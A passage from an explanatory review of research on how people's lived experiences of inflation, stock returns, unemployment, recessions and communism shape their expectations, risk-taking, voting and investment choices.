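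Bad experiences can make managers more or less cautious, depending on their severity. Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau, in *What doesn’t kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, studied chief executives of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US companies, who had lived through fatal natural disasters early in life. Those who had seen the worst consequences ran their companies conservatively, while those who had been through a disaster without extreme consequences took more risk than usual, as shown by their companies' borrowing, cash holdings and takeovers. According to the University of Oregon's *Building the Risk-Loving CEO*, the mild events killed no more than one person and caused less than $10,000 of damage.

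One possible explanation is that people who come through a disaster unharmed learn that danger is survivable. The result is a problem for any model in which a worse experience always produces more caution. In a straight-line fit to these executives, the two groups' responses would partly cancel out, and early disasters might seem to have little effect. The sample also includes only people who reached the top of large companies, so it cannot show how such disasters affect everyone else.

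### East and West Germany

The effect of past economic growth on investing may also depend on the economic system people grew up in. Cordes and Dierkes (2017), in *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, asked whether the growth that Germans had lived through predicted whether they owned shares. It did for people who grew up in the market economy of West Germany, and recent growth mattered more than earlier growth. This pattern did not hold for people who grew up in communist East Germany.

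Cordes and Dierkes were interested in political education, and East German schools taught a very different view of capitalism. But East Germans had also lived in a market economy only since reunification, so they had fewer relevant years to learn from. Growth under central planning is weak evidence of whether private shares are a good investment, yet a formula that counts experience from birth would include those years.

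## How does experience change expectations about inflation, jobs and housing?

Surveys can measure people's inflation expectations directly, whereas portfolios also reflect tastes. The University of Michigan has asked American households what they expect prices to do since 1953. Malmendier and Nagel used 57 years of the answers in the final version of their inflation paper (2016). They grouped people aged 25 to 74 by year of birth and averaged each group's forecast for the coming year. Then they tested whether differences in the inflation each group had lived through predicted differences between the groups' forecasts in the same quarter.

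### Young and old around 1980

The age groups disagreed most in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when people under 40 expected more inflation than people over 60. The gap reached almost 3 percentage points. Both groups had just lived through the high inflation of the 1970s, but the older group had also known the low inflation of the 1950s and 1960s. The gap faded by the 1990s, after many years of moderate inflation. Youth itself cannot explain the gap, because in other periods older people expected more inflation than the young.

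The published estimate of θ, the constant in the θ/age learning rule, is 3.044, with a standard error of 0.233. At that value, the 1970s made up about 71% of the weighted experience of a 30-year-old in 1980, but only 40% of a 65-year-old's. By 1995, when the younger person was 45, their share had fallen to about 21%.

Malmendier and Nagel allowed for the possibility that high inflation in childhood, perhaps conveyed by worried parents, leaves an especially strong impression. Their estimate of θ does not support this, since θ would have been below 1 if early years counted for more than recent ones.

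The estimated sensitivity to experience, β, is 0.672, so if the experiences of two groups imply forecasts that differ by 1 point, their actual forecasts differ by about two-thirds of a point.

Differences in how much petrol each age group buys do not seem to explain the result, since controlling for petrol prices did not change it significantly. Replacing the dummies for each quarter with professional forecasts also left β almost unchanged, at 0.664, but raised θ to about 4. The estimates all imply that recent years count for more, but how much more depends on the specification.

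In this model, people learn how high inflation usually is, and how persistent it is, from the inflation they have lived through. Persistence is how much of an unusual rise carries over into the next quarter. People who were young in 1980 had reason to think that inflation was both high and persistent.

The model uses national inflation, but people also notice the prices they pay themselves. Malmendier describes a study by D'Acunto and colleagues that matched households' inflation forecasts to records of their shopping. They divided households into eight groups by how much the prices of their purchases had risen. The top group expected about half a percentage point more inflation than the bottom group, when actual inflation was around 1%. Forecasts followed these price changes more closely when the researchers weighted products by how often a household bought them rather than by how much it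 spent, which suggests that repeated exposure matters more than the amount spent.

### Do central bankers escape the effect?

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, is a hard test of whether expertise removes experience effects, because its members have a professional staff to collect data and run forecasting models. In *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017) calculated the inflation forecast implied by each member's lifetime experience of inflation. These calculated forecasts predicted the members' own forecasts, the tone of their speeches and their votes.

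The baseline probability that a member votes against the chair's proposal, in either direction, is only 2–4%. Of two members at the same meeting whose experience-based forecasts differed by a typical amount (one standard deviation), the one with the higher forecast was about a third more likely to dissent in favour of tighter policy and about a third less likely to dissent in favour of looser policy. This is a large relative difference, but it amounts to only about one percentage point. The average experience of the members present also helped to explain the interest rate the committee chose.

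For the forecasts, Malmendier extended the original data to cover 1992 to 2007. The gap between members' experience-based forecasts and the staff forecast explained about 35% of the variation in the gap between their actual forecasts and the staff forecast. This result also holds with controls for each date, which remove anything the members had in common at the time, so it doesn't come only from subtracting the same staff forecast from both. Romer and Romer had earlier found that when members departed from the staff forecast, they tended to make it less accurate, so members' experience probably didn't give them useful insight that the staff lacked.

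Much of this evidence depends on whether committee members lived through the high inflation of the 1970s, and at what age. Henry Wallich, a Fed governor from 1975 to 1986, had a more extreme history. He was born in Berlin in 1914 and lived through the German hyperinflation of 1923 as a child. He holds the committee's record for dissents, with 27. His colleague Nancy Teeters later recalled that for people like him "fighting inflation was the only thing". Malmendier and her co-authors had to add a separate variable for Wallich's experience of hyperinflation.

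The study shows that expertise does not remove the effect, but testing whether expertise weakens it would require comparing the committee with ordinary households on the same forecasts.

### Mortgages and home ownership

People who expect high inflation find fixed-rate mortgages more attractive, because interest rates tend to rise with inflation and would push up the payments on an adjustable-rate loan. Malmendier summarizes a study by Botsch and Malmendier that used a survey of both borrowers and the companies handling their loans. They estimate that each extra percentage point of experienced inflation made borrowers willing to pay 0.06 to 0.14 percentage points more interest for a fixed rate. Households that would otherwise have chosen an adjustable rate paid an extra $8,000 to $16,000 over their expected time in the home.

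The researchers estimate that, given the relative costs, baby boomers should have taken out a million fewer fixed-rate mortgages in the late 1980s and half a million fewer in the late 1990s. A fixed rate protects against rising interest rates, and many borrowers kept overpaying for that protection after inflation had come down. They resemble the agent that keeps collecting keys after someone has unlocked the chests. But unlike the keys, the protection never became useless, and the number of excess mortgages halved in about a decade.

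Experience of inflation also predicts whether people own a home. In work first circulated in 2018, Malmendier and Wellsjo surveyed 700 homeowners in several European countries. About half named protection against inflation as a good reason to buy. A third said concern about inflation had influenced their own purchase, and most of them had lived through high inflation.

Immigrants to the United States bring different inflation histories to the same housing market, so comparing them avoids differences between countries in rent laws, taxes and banks. Among these immigrants, a one-unit rise in the logarithm of experienced inflation was associated with a 4-percentage-point increase in the chance of owning a home. The same rise was associated with an 18-point increase across 22 European countries, but only a 3-point increase among people within the same country. The smaller estimates are more credible,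 and most of the 18 points probably reflects other differences between countries.

People's experience of inflation predicted home ownership more strongly and reliably than their experience of house prices did, although house-price records are more limited. This complicates the idea that experience effects are domain-specific, because house prices should matter most for housing if each market were its own domain. Expectations about inflation are relevant to any decision in which inflation matters, including whether to buy a house.

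### Unemployment and spending

Experience of unemployment also affects how much people spend. Malmendier and Shen used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed the same American households for decades. Malmendier reports that people who had lived through more unemployment were more pessimistic about their future finances and spent less, even after the researchers controlled for income, wealth, employment status and the usual changes in spending over a lifetime. Rossmann likewise found that people's experience of national unemployment predicts how they expect it to change.

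Malmendier and Shen found no correlation between households' more distant unemployment experiences and their later income, after controlling for current income, wealth and employment. This suggests that the pessimism is unwarranted. The more affected households also built up more wealth. Unnecessary caution explains this better than hidden poverty, since people who spend less because they are poor should not end up with more savings. The caution could come from a gloomy forecast or from a habit of saving learned when money was short.

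National, state and personal unemployment each had an effect, and personal unemployment had the strongest. The national and state results are easier to interpret, because losing a job also changes a person's circumstances.

### A hyperinflation that few people alive experienced

By October 1923, the German mark had fallen to one six-billionth of its pre-war value. Very few people alive today remember this, but traces of it still appear in modern surveys. For *The Long-term Effects of Inflation on Inflation Expectations*, Braggion, von Meyerinck and colleagues (2024) collected monthly price records from the 1920s for 633 German towns, which the statistical office had gathered at the time for use in wage negotiations. Inflation was extreme in every town, but the rate varied between towns.

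The researchers linked these records to three present-day surveys of German households. The largest set of results comes from about 31,000 people surveyed between 2013 and 2017. The researchers divided areas into ten groups by their inflation between 1920 and 1924. Among people surveyed in the same state and month, those in the highest-inflation group expected inflation over the next year to be 1.9 percentage points higher than those in the lowest did. Within the same county, the difference was 1.1 points. Actual inflation averaged only 0.7% during the survey period.

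Braggion and colleagues collected almost seven million prices from the websites of 184 supermarkets in 2022 to check whether places that had more inflation in the 1920s still have more today. They found no significant link. Inflation in the 1920s also did not predict what people expected of house prices, interest rates or shares, so the result is probably not due to general local pessimism.

Taken year by year, local inflation in 1920 and 1922 predicts expectations today, but inflation in 1921 and 1923 does not, even though prices were rising fastest in 1923. The researchers suggest that people remember the early part of an event best, but that does not explain why 1921 has no effect. A pattern this uneven could be partly chance.

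The researchers propose that the memory could have survived because parents told their children and communities kept the subject alive. The link is weaker among households with a migration background, whose ancestors probably did not live through the hyperinflation. In places that had more inflation in the 1920s, newspapers today also publish more articles about inflation, and local politicians give more speeches about it. The researchers found similar effects, though with less statistical certainty, in parts of Poland that belonged to Germany in the 1920s. These effects were strongest where fewer Germans had been expelled after the Second World War.

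Almost nobody in the surveys lived through the event, so this is not an experience effect as defined here. It shows that second-hand knowledge can also have a lasting influence, at least when it comes from family and neighbours and is often repeated. Living through an event and hearing about it therefore differ less sharply than the basic theory suggests, and estimates of the effect of personal experience may include some of what parents passed on.

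### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

The return of high inflation after the Covid-19 pandemic let economists test again whether experience shapes inflation expectations. If θ is 3.044, two years of high inflation make up about 22% of a 25-year-old's weighted experience and 9% of a 65-year-old's, so young people should have raised their forecasts more than older people did.

In *How Inflation Expectations De-Anchor*, Gennaioli, Leva and colleagues (2024) examined the New York Fed's survey of consumers. Americans in the survey had expected inflation of around 3% for years, but their forecasts passed 5% in about April 2021 and later reached 7%. People over 65 reacted faster and more strongly than people under 45, who then caught up. The older group did so even though the prices of the things they buy had risen less at that point. The researchers found that older people also reacted first in a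 second American survey and in surveys from Britain, the euro area and Japan.

Gennaioli and colleagues explain this through memory. In their account, a current event brings similar past events to mind, however old they are. Inflation of 8% reminded older people of the 1970s, which they had little reason to think about while inflation was low. Young people had no memories of high inflation, but soon acquired them. In this model, recent and early experiences are easier to recall than those in between.

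Some of the researchers' evidence comes from asking the same people about inflation in two ways. People expected 5.0% on average when they gave a single figure, but their answers implied only 4.0% when they gave probabilities for a list of ranges, some of which involved falling prices. A person with one consistent belief should give the same forecast both times. The researchers argue that people forget about falling prices until a question mentions them.

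A similar age difference had appeared at the start of the pandemic. *Consumer memory, inflation expectations and the interpretation of shocks* (Heim, Strauch and Züllig, 2022) compared Americans' inflation forecasts from before and after the outbreak. People born after the early 1970s lowered theirs, by 1 to 2 points relative to older people. Inflation had fallen in every recession of the younger group's adult lives, while older people remembered the 1970s, when prices and unemployment had risen together. The difference came from the kind of recession people had known, which an average of past inflation rates leaves out.

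Forecasts may have jumped quickly partly because people began paying more attention to inflation. Pfäuti (2025), in *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges (Revised)*, estimates that people's attention to inflation doubles once inflation exceeds 4%. But a threshold that is the same for everyone would not explain why older people's forecasts jumped first.

In principle, the experience-based model allows older people to react more to a rise in inflation, because it includes the persistence of inflation as well as its average. In Malmendier and Nagel's estimates for 2009, young people saw almost no persistence in inflation, while older people still saw a good deal. Someone who expects a rise in inflation to be brief has little reason to change their forecast. Gennaioli and colleagues nevertheless conclude that learning from experience cannot explain the sudden jump, the stronger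 reaction of the old or the later decline.

Learning about persistence helps the model more in explaining long-run forecasts, which stayed stable through the surge. *Seemingly Anchored Inflation Expectations* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2026) argues that decades of short-lived changes in inflation had taught people to expect a surprise this year to have little effect on inflation in the distant future. Economists usually credit this stability to central banks' inflation targets, but the model also predicts that sensitivity to surprises should have fallen most among younger people since the 1980s, and the survey data support this. In simulations, another long spell of persistent inflation would make long-run forecasts much more sensitive to surprises again.

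### Did expectations come down with inflation?

Memories of inflation falling may help expectations to fall. *Lifetime Memories of Inflation* (Salle, Gorodnichenko and Coibion, 2023) surveyed more than 10,000 Dutch people, most of them in early 2023. Those who remembered living through an earlier fall in inflation expected lower inflation in future. Optimism could have prompted these memories rather than resulted from them, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They randomly assigned some participants to a short game of predicting past Dutch inflation one year at a time, with the right answer shown after each guess.

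People who played through the falling inflation of the 1980s or the stable inflation of the 2000s lowered their inflation forecasts substantially. Playing through the rising inflation of the 1970s had little effect, perhaps because prices were already rising fast when they played. One to five months later, people who had played the 1980s version were more likely to say they remembered living through a fall in inflation, so a few minutes of prediction and feedback had partly substituted for experience. But in a parallel experiment with students, much longer games had no greater effect.

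Whether American inflation expectations came back down after the surge depends on the survey. Gorodnichenko and Coibion (2025), in *What’s happening with inflation expectations?*, point out that forecasts in the Michigan survey had stayed high, while those in the New York Fed's survey were low and looked anchored. Baumann, Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *Do Inflation Expectations Become More Anchored During a Disinflation Episode?*, found that euro area firms' short-term forecasts fell steadily towards the central bank's target. But some firms still expected high inflation in the longer term, and longer-term forecasts became more sensitive to short-term ones.

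Expectations have since risen again in the New York Fed's survey. According to Wolf Street's *Consumer “Inflation Expectations” Throw the Fed another Curveball* (2026), the typical forecast for inflation three years ahead stayed at 3.0% throughout 2025 and reached 3.34% in June 2026, the highest in four years. Inflation itself had been picking up since mid-2025, so the rise is not clear evidence that 2021–23 left a lasting mark. Professional forecasters have been steadier, and the Cleveland Fed's *How Anchored Are Short-Run Inflation Expectations Today?* (2026) describes their one-year forecasts as still well anchored.

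It is too early to tell whether the surge will affect the young for decades. If θ stays at 3.044, the two years that made up 22% of a 25-year-old's weighted experience will make up less than 4% by the time that person is 45. If the difference between generations is still large in the 2040s, that would be evidence against the model's emphasis on recent years.

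## Do the early years of life count for more than later ones?

In the main estimates for share ownership and inflation forecasts, recent years count for more than early ones. Research on political and social attitudes often suggests the opposite. The impressionable-years hypothesis, which is central to that research, holds that people form their basic attitudes in late adolescence and early adulthood, usually defined as ages 18 to 25, and change them little afterwards. For investors, adding a hump to the weights did not improve the fit, though Malmendier cautions that the data may be too weak to settle the question.

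### A short record or a sensitive age?

When young people react strongly to a crash, it could be because youth is a sensitive age, or only because one bad year makes up more of their shorter experience. The two explanations make different predictions about later years. The table tracks a single shock in two people's lifetime averages, using the weighting formula with λ = 1.3, the US estimate for share ownership.

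| Years since the shock | Weight for someone aged 20 at the time | Weight for someone aged 40 at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| 40 | 0.9% | 1.2% |

At first the shock has about twice as much weight for the younger person as for the person who was 40. But each new year adds proportionally more to a shorter history of experience, so the shock's weight falls faster for the younger person. After a little over 20 years, it has more weight for the older person. If people were especially sensitive to experiences in youth, the younger person should remain more affected.

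Under the same weights, a shock at age 40 counts about two and a half times as much to a 60-year-old as an equal shock at age 20. If there were a sensitive period around 20, the earlier shock would count more. So a strong reaction among the young just after a crash is poor evidence for the impressionable-years hypothesis, and the better test is who is still affected decades later. Malmendier leaves open whether older people give more weight than younger people to shocks from 35 or 40 years ago.

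### Do attitudes settle with age?

The best-known early evidence is a 1989 study by Krosnick and Alwin. They used two American election surveys that each interviewed the same people three times. The first followed 1,132 adults in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and the second followed 1,320 in 1972, 1974 and 1976. People aged 18 to 25 were the most likely to change their political attitudes, and this openness dropped immediately after that age. Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2009) describe the study in *Growing Up in a Recession*, where they summarize the older research, although a journal later retracted their own results.

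The age groups were fairly small, and the study could not separate the effect of being young from the effect of belonging to a particular generation. It shows that young people's attitudes change more easily, but four years is too short to test the other half of the hypothesis, that attitudes formed at 20 last until 60.

The increasing-persistence hypothesis, a milder rival, holds that people become gradually less responsive as they age, with no especially impressionable period. Malmendier and Nagel's θ/age rule is a version of this idea, because the response to each surprise shrinks with age. Economists who use that rule therefore agree with researchers who favour the impressionable-years hypothesis that the young are more easily influenced, but the two groups disagree about whether early impressions outweigh later ones in the end.

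Young adults might also change their minds more because more happens to them, such as leaving home or starting work. *Opening "Openness to Change"*, a paper in *Political Research Quarterly*, tests this with the Watergate scandal, which reached Americans of all ages at once. With exposure held constant, the young were still more sensitive, which the paper interprets as confirming the impressionable-years hypothesis. But if people simply averaged their experiences, those with few political memories would also react more strongly to Watergate, and the test doesn't rule out this explanation.

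### Which years shape a vote?

The most detailed estimates of how much each age counts come from Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2021), in *The Great Society, Reagan’s Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting*. They began with white voters in the elections from 2000 to 2016, whose support for Republicans varied with age in a different pattern at each election. When they plotted support by year of birth instead, the curves lined up. Support peaked among people born around 1941 and 1968, and dipped among those born around 1952.

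To explain this, they treat a voter's leaning as a running tally of the political events the person has lived through. They measure each year's events by subtracting 50 from the president's approval rating, and they reverse the sign if the president is a Democrat, so that positive numbers favour Republicans. They then multiply each year's number by a weight that depends on the voter's age at the time. For example, Ronald Reagan's approval averaged 66% in 1981, so that year adds 16 times the weight for age 14 to the tally of someone born in 1967.

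This method lets the weights rise and fall with age in any smooth pattern, which a formula with a single λ cannot do. Ghitza and colleagues fitted the weights to 215,693 survey responses from elections between 1960 and 2016. The weights start near zero in infancy, peak between about 14 and 24, and return to zero at around 60. Events at age 18 count for nearly three times as much as events later in life. A generation's preferred party is more or less settled by 40.

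A hump like this did not improve the fit for investors. Part of the difference may be statistical power, since a hump can be hard to find even where one exists, and Malmendier and Nagel had about a quarter as many observations. Ghitza and colleagues point out that when Bartels and Jackman earlier estimated age weights from a single election survey, the weights swung between positive and negative, and almost none were distinguishable from zero.

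The tally is limited too, because it does not allow old impressions to fade. An event at 18 has the same weight in a vote at 30 as in a vote at 60, whereas in the economists' formula its weight shrinks every year. Ghitza and colleagues therefore assume that impressions last when they estimate which ages leave the strongest ones. The alignment of the curves by birth year makes this assumption plausible, but the alignment covers only 16 years. However many people the surveys reached, they all lived through the same national history, in which popularity shifted between the parties only a few times.

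The pattern is also much weaker among minority voters, for whom the effect of past events was less than half as large as for white voters. Among white voters outside the South, the full model explained 59% of the variation in voting, compared with 29% for a model that included only the election and the voter's group. Among minority voters, the full model explained 43%, compared with 32% for the simpler one. Ghitza and colleagues speculate that African Americans vote Democratic too consistently for generations to differ much, and that many immigrants were living in other countries at the age that matters.

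Young voters were not clearly more responsive to everything. Each election also had its own swing, which the approval ratings did not capture. This swing was about as large for the old as for the young among Southern whites and minorities, and between 0% and 40% larger for the young among other white voters.

Very intense periods can also have a large effect at ages that carry little weight. People born in 1952 were about 9 to 14, younger than the peak ages, when Democrats were most popular in the 1960s. Those years still moved them so far towards the Democrats that it took roughly 25 years of mostly pro-Republican events to bring them back to neutral.

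### A retracted study of recessions

Giuliano and Spilimbergo's *Growing up in a Recession* (2014) was for several years the leading evidence that economic shocks matter most in early adulthood. They used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972. The survey records where people lived at 16, so they could check whether that region had a severe recession when the person was 18 to 25. They counted a recession as severe if the region's real income per person fell by more than 3.4% in a year, a threshold that picked out the worst tenth of regional growth rates since 1929.

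People of the same age had lived through different recessions depending on their region, so Giuliano and Spilimbergo did not have to rely on differences between generations alone. They reported that people who had experienced a recession between the ages of 18 and 25 were more likely to think that success depends on luck, to favour redistribution and to vote for left-wing parties. Recessions at other ages seemed to have little or no effect, except that those experienced between 26 and 33 also influenced political views.

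In January 2023 the authors and the journal's editors withdrew the article. According to the Review of Economic Studies, in *Retraction of: Growing up in a Recession*, the findings cannot be replicated, probably because of an accidental coding error. The original code and data no longer exist, and a new analysis of very similar data did not support the results. The paper had included many robustness checks, including a test with made-up recessions that correctly found no effect, but such checks offer little protection against a coding error.

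The retraction removes this study as evidence, but it does not show that recessions in youth have no effect. *Recession experiences during early adulthood shape prosocial attitudes later in life* (Bietenbeck, Sunde and Thiemann, 2025) examined a different outcome, willingness to act for the benefit of others. It compared about 64,000 people from 75 birth cohorts in 74 countries and found that those who had lived through a recession in early adulthood were less prosocial later. In the 2023 working paper, the effect appeared only for recessions experienced between the ages of 18 and 25, and mainly among men.

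The lack of an effect at other ages distinguishes this result from averaging with more weight on recent years. Under that kind of averaging, a recession at 35 should matter more to a 60-year-old than one at 20. But a study with the same age window failed, so this finding needs confirmation from other data.

### Growing up under communism

While Germany was divided, its people grew up under two very different economic systems. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans wanted a larger role for the state than West Germans did, and that the difference was greatest among older people. In the 2005 version, they note that these older people had lived under communism longer, and that the difference remained after controlling for economic incentives.

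The age pattern fits accumulated experience better than it fits a short sensitive period. East Germans born in 1930 and in 1965 both spent the years from 18 to 25 under communist rule. If only those years mattered, communism should have affected both groups about equally. With λ = 1, though, communism made up about 75% of the older group's weighted experience in 1997 and 61% of the younger group's. But the older group may also have changed less after 1990 because people change more slowly as they age, which would produce the same pattern.

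Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that East and West German attitudes would take one to two generations to converge completely. Later data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, suggest that it will take longer. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to say that the state should be mainly responsible for people's financial security in circumstances such as illness and old age. The gap narrowed by 4 to 7 points over the next five years. Between 2002 and 2017, the gap hardly changed on most of the questions, and the little it did narrow was mainly because younger generations replaced older ones.

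Averaging with λ = 1 would predict faster change than political attitudes seem to show. For an East German born in 1965, communism's share of weighted experience should have halved between 2002 and 2017, from about 46% to 23%. But present surroundings also matter, and higher unemployment in the East accounts for some of the gap between East and West. Families can also pass attitudes on. Even young people born after reunification leaned towards a larger role for the state if their parents came from the East.

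*The Long-Lasting Effects of Living under Communism on Attitudes towards Financial Markets* (Laudenbach, Malmendier and Niessen-Ruenzi, 2026) found a similar difference in attitudes to the stock market. Surveys and records from banks and brokers showed that, decades after reunification, East Germans still invested significantly less in shares than West Germans and thought less well of capital markets. According to an earlier abstract of the study, the effect depended on how long and how intensely people had been exposed to communist ideology.

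The effect also depended on whether people's experiences had been good. It was strongest among those with positive experiences, such as living in a "showcase city" or having a local Olympic champion, and it reversed among those who had suffered religious oppression or heavy pollution, or who could not receive Western television. These comparisons are more convincing than memories alone, because people might remember the old system fondly if they are unhappy now, but few of them chose their town's pollution or television reception. In the 2020 draft, the quality of people's experiences also predicted how quickly their attitudes converged with those in the West. Two people of the same age who spent equally long under communism could therefore draw opposite lessons from it, and a formula based only on age and distance in time would not capture that difference.

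### How could researchers tell the difference?

The most direct test would be to take people who experienced similar shocks at different ages and measure their attitudes or investments soon afterward and again 30 years later. Regional recessions would be useful because they affect some people of a given age and spare others. If the young react strongly only because their records are short, their extra reaction should shrink and eventually reverse, as it does in the table, whereas it should last if they are truly more sensitive.

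Surveys taken at a single later date can help if they cover enough shocks. Researchers could compare 60-year-olds who lived through a recession at 20 with 60-year-olds who lived through an equally large one at 40. They would need to let the weight on each recession depend on both the person's age at the time and the years since. The usual λ formula ties these two effects together, and the voting model leaves out the years since.

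A faster test would look at people who are new to a market but not young. A 45-year-old East German in 1990 had no adult experience of a stock market. That person should have reacted to the next crash much as a young West German did if the length of relevant experience matters, but more like a middle-aged West German if youth itself matters. Malmendier and her colleagues apply the same reasoning to international investors, treating those who invest in a country they know little about as similar to young people. Their model predicts that such investors will overreact to bad news and pull their money out, which is what investors tend to do in foreign crises. This fits the explanation based on length of experience, although investors have other reasons to bring money home in a crisis.

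### Why might politics differ from prices?

The case for a formative period is strongest for party preference, at least among white Americans, and more tentative for social attitudes such as prosociality. The estimates for stock returns and inflation put more weight on recent years. Rossmann's estimates for business conditions weight the years nearly equally, and none of the other economic estimates puts relatively more weight on youth. Rossmann also found that men put more weight on distant years than women did for all three kinds of expectation, so the balance between old and recent experience varies between people as well as between topics.

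Feedback may explain the difference. Prices and share values change constantly, and a household that expects 8% inflation will soon notice if prices rise by only 2%. Political views rarely meet such a clear test. People also gather friends who share their outlook, which Giuliano and Spilimbergo list among earlier researchers' explanations for why attitudes become more stable with age. A person's later experience may then partly reflect their earlier views rather than test them independently.

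People may avoid shares because of a forecast or a moral belief. An American who avoids them after a crash may expect poor returns, a forecast that later good years can correct. An East German may instead believe there is something wrong with making money from capital, and a rising market does little to change that belief.

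## Does experience change beliefs or preferences, and what else could explain the pattern?

People who have lived through poor stock returns hold fewer shares, but we cannot learn why from their portfolios alone. A standard formula in finance shows the problem:

share of savings in stocks = (expected return on stocks − return on a safe asset) ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

Risk aversion measures how much a person dislikes risk, and variance measures how widely they expect returns to swing. Suppose someone expects stocks to beat a savings account by 6 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 20 points (a variance of 0.04), and has a risk aversion of 3. The formula puts half of their savings in stocks. If they hold only a quarter in stocks after a crash, they may now expect stocks to beat savings by just 3 points, they may expect twice the variance, or their risk aversion may have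 doubled. The first two are changes in belief and the third is a change in preference, but all three produce the same portfolio.

Malmendier thinks the distinction between beliefs and preferences matters less than economists tend to assume. Choices depend on how likely a person thinks an outcome is, multiplied by how much they mind it, so a theorist can often redescribe a belief as a preference. But the distinction matters for how long an effect should last. Good years give a pessimist a reason to raise their forecast but no reason to mind losses less, so a change in preferences should last longer.

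### What investors say they expect

Malmendier and Nagel used investors' forecasts from UBS/Gallup surveys between 1998 and 2007 and found that those who had experienced low returns were more pessimistic about future stock returns. Each extra percentage point of experienced return was associated with an expected market return 0.5 to 0.6 points higher over the next 12 months, and an expected return on the investor's own portfolio 0.6 to 0.7 points higher.

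US households at the 10th and 90th percentiles have experienced returns about 6 percentage points apart, so their forecasts would differ by 3 points or more. That is enough to halve the holding of stocks in the example above. The real effect should be smaller, because investors' holdings respond only weakly to their stated beliefs. Malmendier concludes that beliefs explain an important part of the experience effect, but she does not rule out a change in preferences.

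The usual survey question about willingness to take financial risk cannot show whether experience changes beliefs or preferences. People may refuse risk because they expect low returns from the stock market, even if their dislike of risk has not grown. A cleaner test would offer everyone a gamble with the same known odds.

### Do people become more averse to risk?

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2017), in *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, ran such a test on clients of a large Italian bank. They interviewed the clients in summer 2007, before the financial crisis, and interviewed 666 of them again in June 2009. Each client imagined being in a room and choosing either to open one of two doors, one hiding €10,000 and the other nothing, or to take a service door that led to a smaller, guaranteed sum. The interviewer raised the guaranteed sum until the client preferred it to the gamble.

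In 2007 the average client would have given up the gamble, which paid €5,000 on average, for about €4,000. In 2009 the average client would have accepted about €2,800. The share of clients who wanted no financial risk rose from 16% to 43%. Pessimism about stocks cannot easily explain why clients would accept less for the gamble, because its odds did not depend on the stock market.

Guiso and colleagues then tested other explanations for the rise in risk aversion. Risk aversion rose about as much among the 295 clients who had lost no money on their investments as among everyone else, so lost wealth was not the main cause. Risk aversion also rose as much among pensioners and government employees, whose incomes were secure. Clients' average forecast for stock returns fell from 7.3% to 4.5%, but those whose forecasts fell most were not the ones whose risk aversion rose most.

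Fear remained a possible cause, so the researchers tested it by showing some students five minutes of a violent horror film. These students demanded a 27% larger discount to face a gamble than students who had not seen the film. The whole effect came from those who disliked horror films. In a similar experiment by Cohn and colleagues, financial professionals became more fearful and more averse to risk after reading a scenario about a stock market crash.

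The Italian measure is noisy. About a third of the clients seemed to enjoy risk in 2007, and clients' answers to the gamble were only weakly correlated with their answers to the general question. The clients' trading partly supports the result. In the months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, clients who had become more averse to risk on the general question sold an average of 5.2% of their risky assets a month, compared with 2.1% for the others. This difference was only marginally significant, and no clear difference appeared when the researchers grouped clients by their answers to the gamble.

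Weber, Weber and Nosić reached a different conclusion in a British study of the same crisis. They surveyed customers of an online broker between September 2008 and June 2009. As the crisis deepened, the customers took less risk, in line with their expectations of lower returns and higher risk, but their attitudes to risk did not change. Guiso and colleagues think the study began too late to detect the change, since markets were already in trouble by September 2008. That is plausible, but it would mean that attitudes shift early and then stay the same while the crisis gets worse.

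Evidence from disasters is also mixed. Early disasters made some chief executives bolder and others more cautious, and the effect showed in their borrowing, cash holdings and takeovers. This looks more like a general attitude to risk than a forecast about one market. But the bolder executives may instead have formed more optimistic beliefs.

None of this shows that a financial crash changes risk preferences for decades, because the Italian clients answered within a year of the worst of the crisis and the students soon after the film. A lasting general fear of risk would also conflict with the main American data, where the effects are domain-specific.

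### Crashes in the laboratory

Experiments can separate the effect of living through a crash from that of reading about it, because researchers randomly assign people to one or the other. Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig (2016), in *Description and experience*, gave 200 people an imaginary €100 to divide each month between a savings account and a fund that followed the Spanish stock index. The researchers used real returns from 1999 to 2013 but changed the dates so that nobody could recognize the market.

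A quarter of the participants invested from the beginning, through a fall of 57%. Another quarter began after that fall, around month 40. The rest began at month 100, half after seeing a graph of past prices that included the early crash and half after seeing one that started after it. The researchers compared everyone's choices from month 100 onwards. A second experiment flipped the sign of the price changes, so that the early crash became a boom. A third repeated the crash but gave new participants the wealth of matching investors from the first experiment.

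| Average share held in stocks | Lived through the event | Began investing after it | Saw it on a graph | Saw a graph without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 22.4% | 26.9% | 37.1% | 38.1% |
| Crash, with matched wealth | 22.4% | 27.5% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Boom | 24.8% | 16.2% | 29.3% | 27.3% |

People who lived through the boom held 8.7 points more in stocks than those who missed it, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The evidence that the crash had an effect is weaker. The differences were 4.5 and 5.1 points, and both 95% confidence intervals include zero. These two estimates are also not independent, because the third experiment reused the crash group from the first. Seeing the crash or boom on a graph made almost no difference, which fits the idea that second-hand knowledge has less effect. But the crash results are too imprecise to show that living through it mattered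 more than seeing it on a graph.

The largest difference in the first experiment was between people who had invested and people who had looked at graphs, whatever the graphs showed. Those who had invested held 13 percentage points less in stocks. Matching the two groups on wealth reduced the gap to 5.3 points, so much of it may have come from how much money people had when the comparison began. Lejarraga and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap arises because people who invest month by month feel every small loss, whereas a graph shows the whole period at once.

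They also fitted the portfolio formula to each participant's choices in the first experiment. The results suggested that the crash affected beliefs about variance rather than average returns, since people who had lived through it seemed to expect bigger swings. They also suggested that the gap between investors and graph readers came from risk aversion. Both conclusions depend on the formula describing people's choices well, and Lejarraga and colleagues doubt that anyone carries out such calculations.

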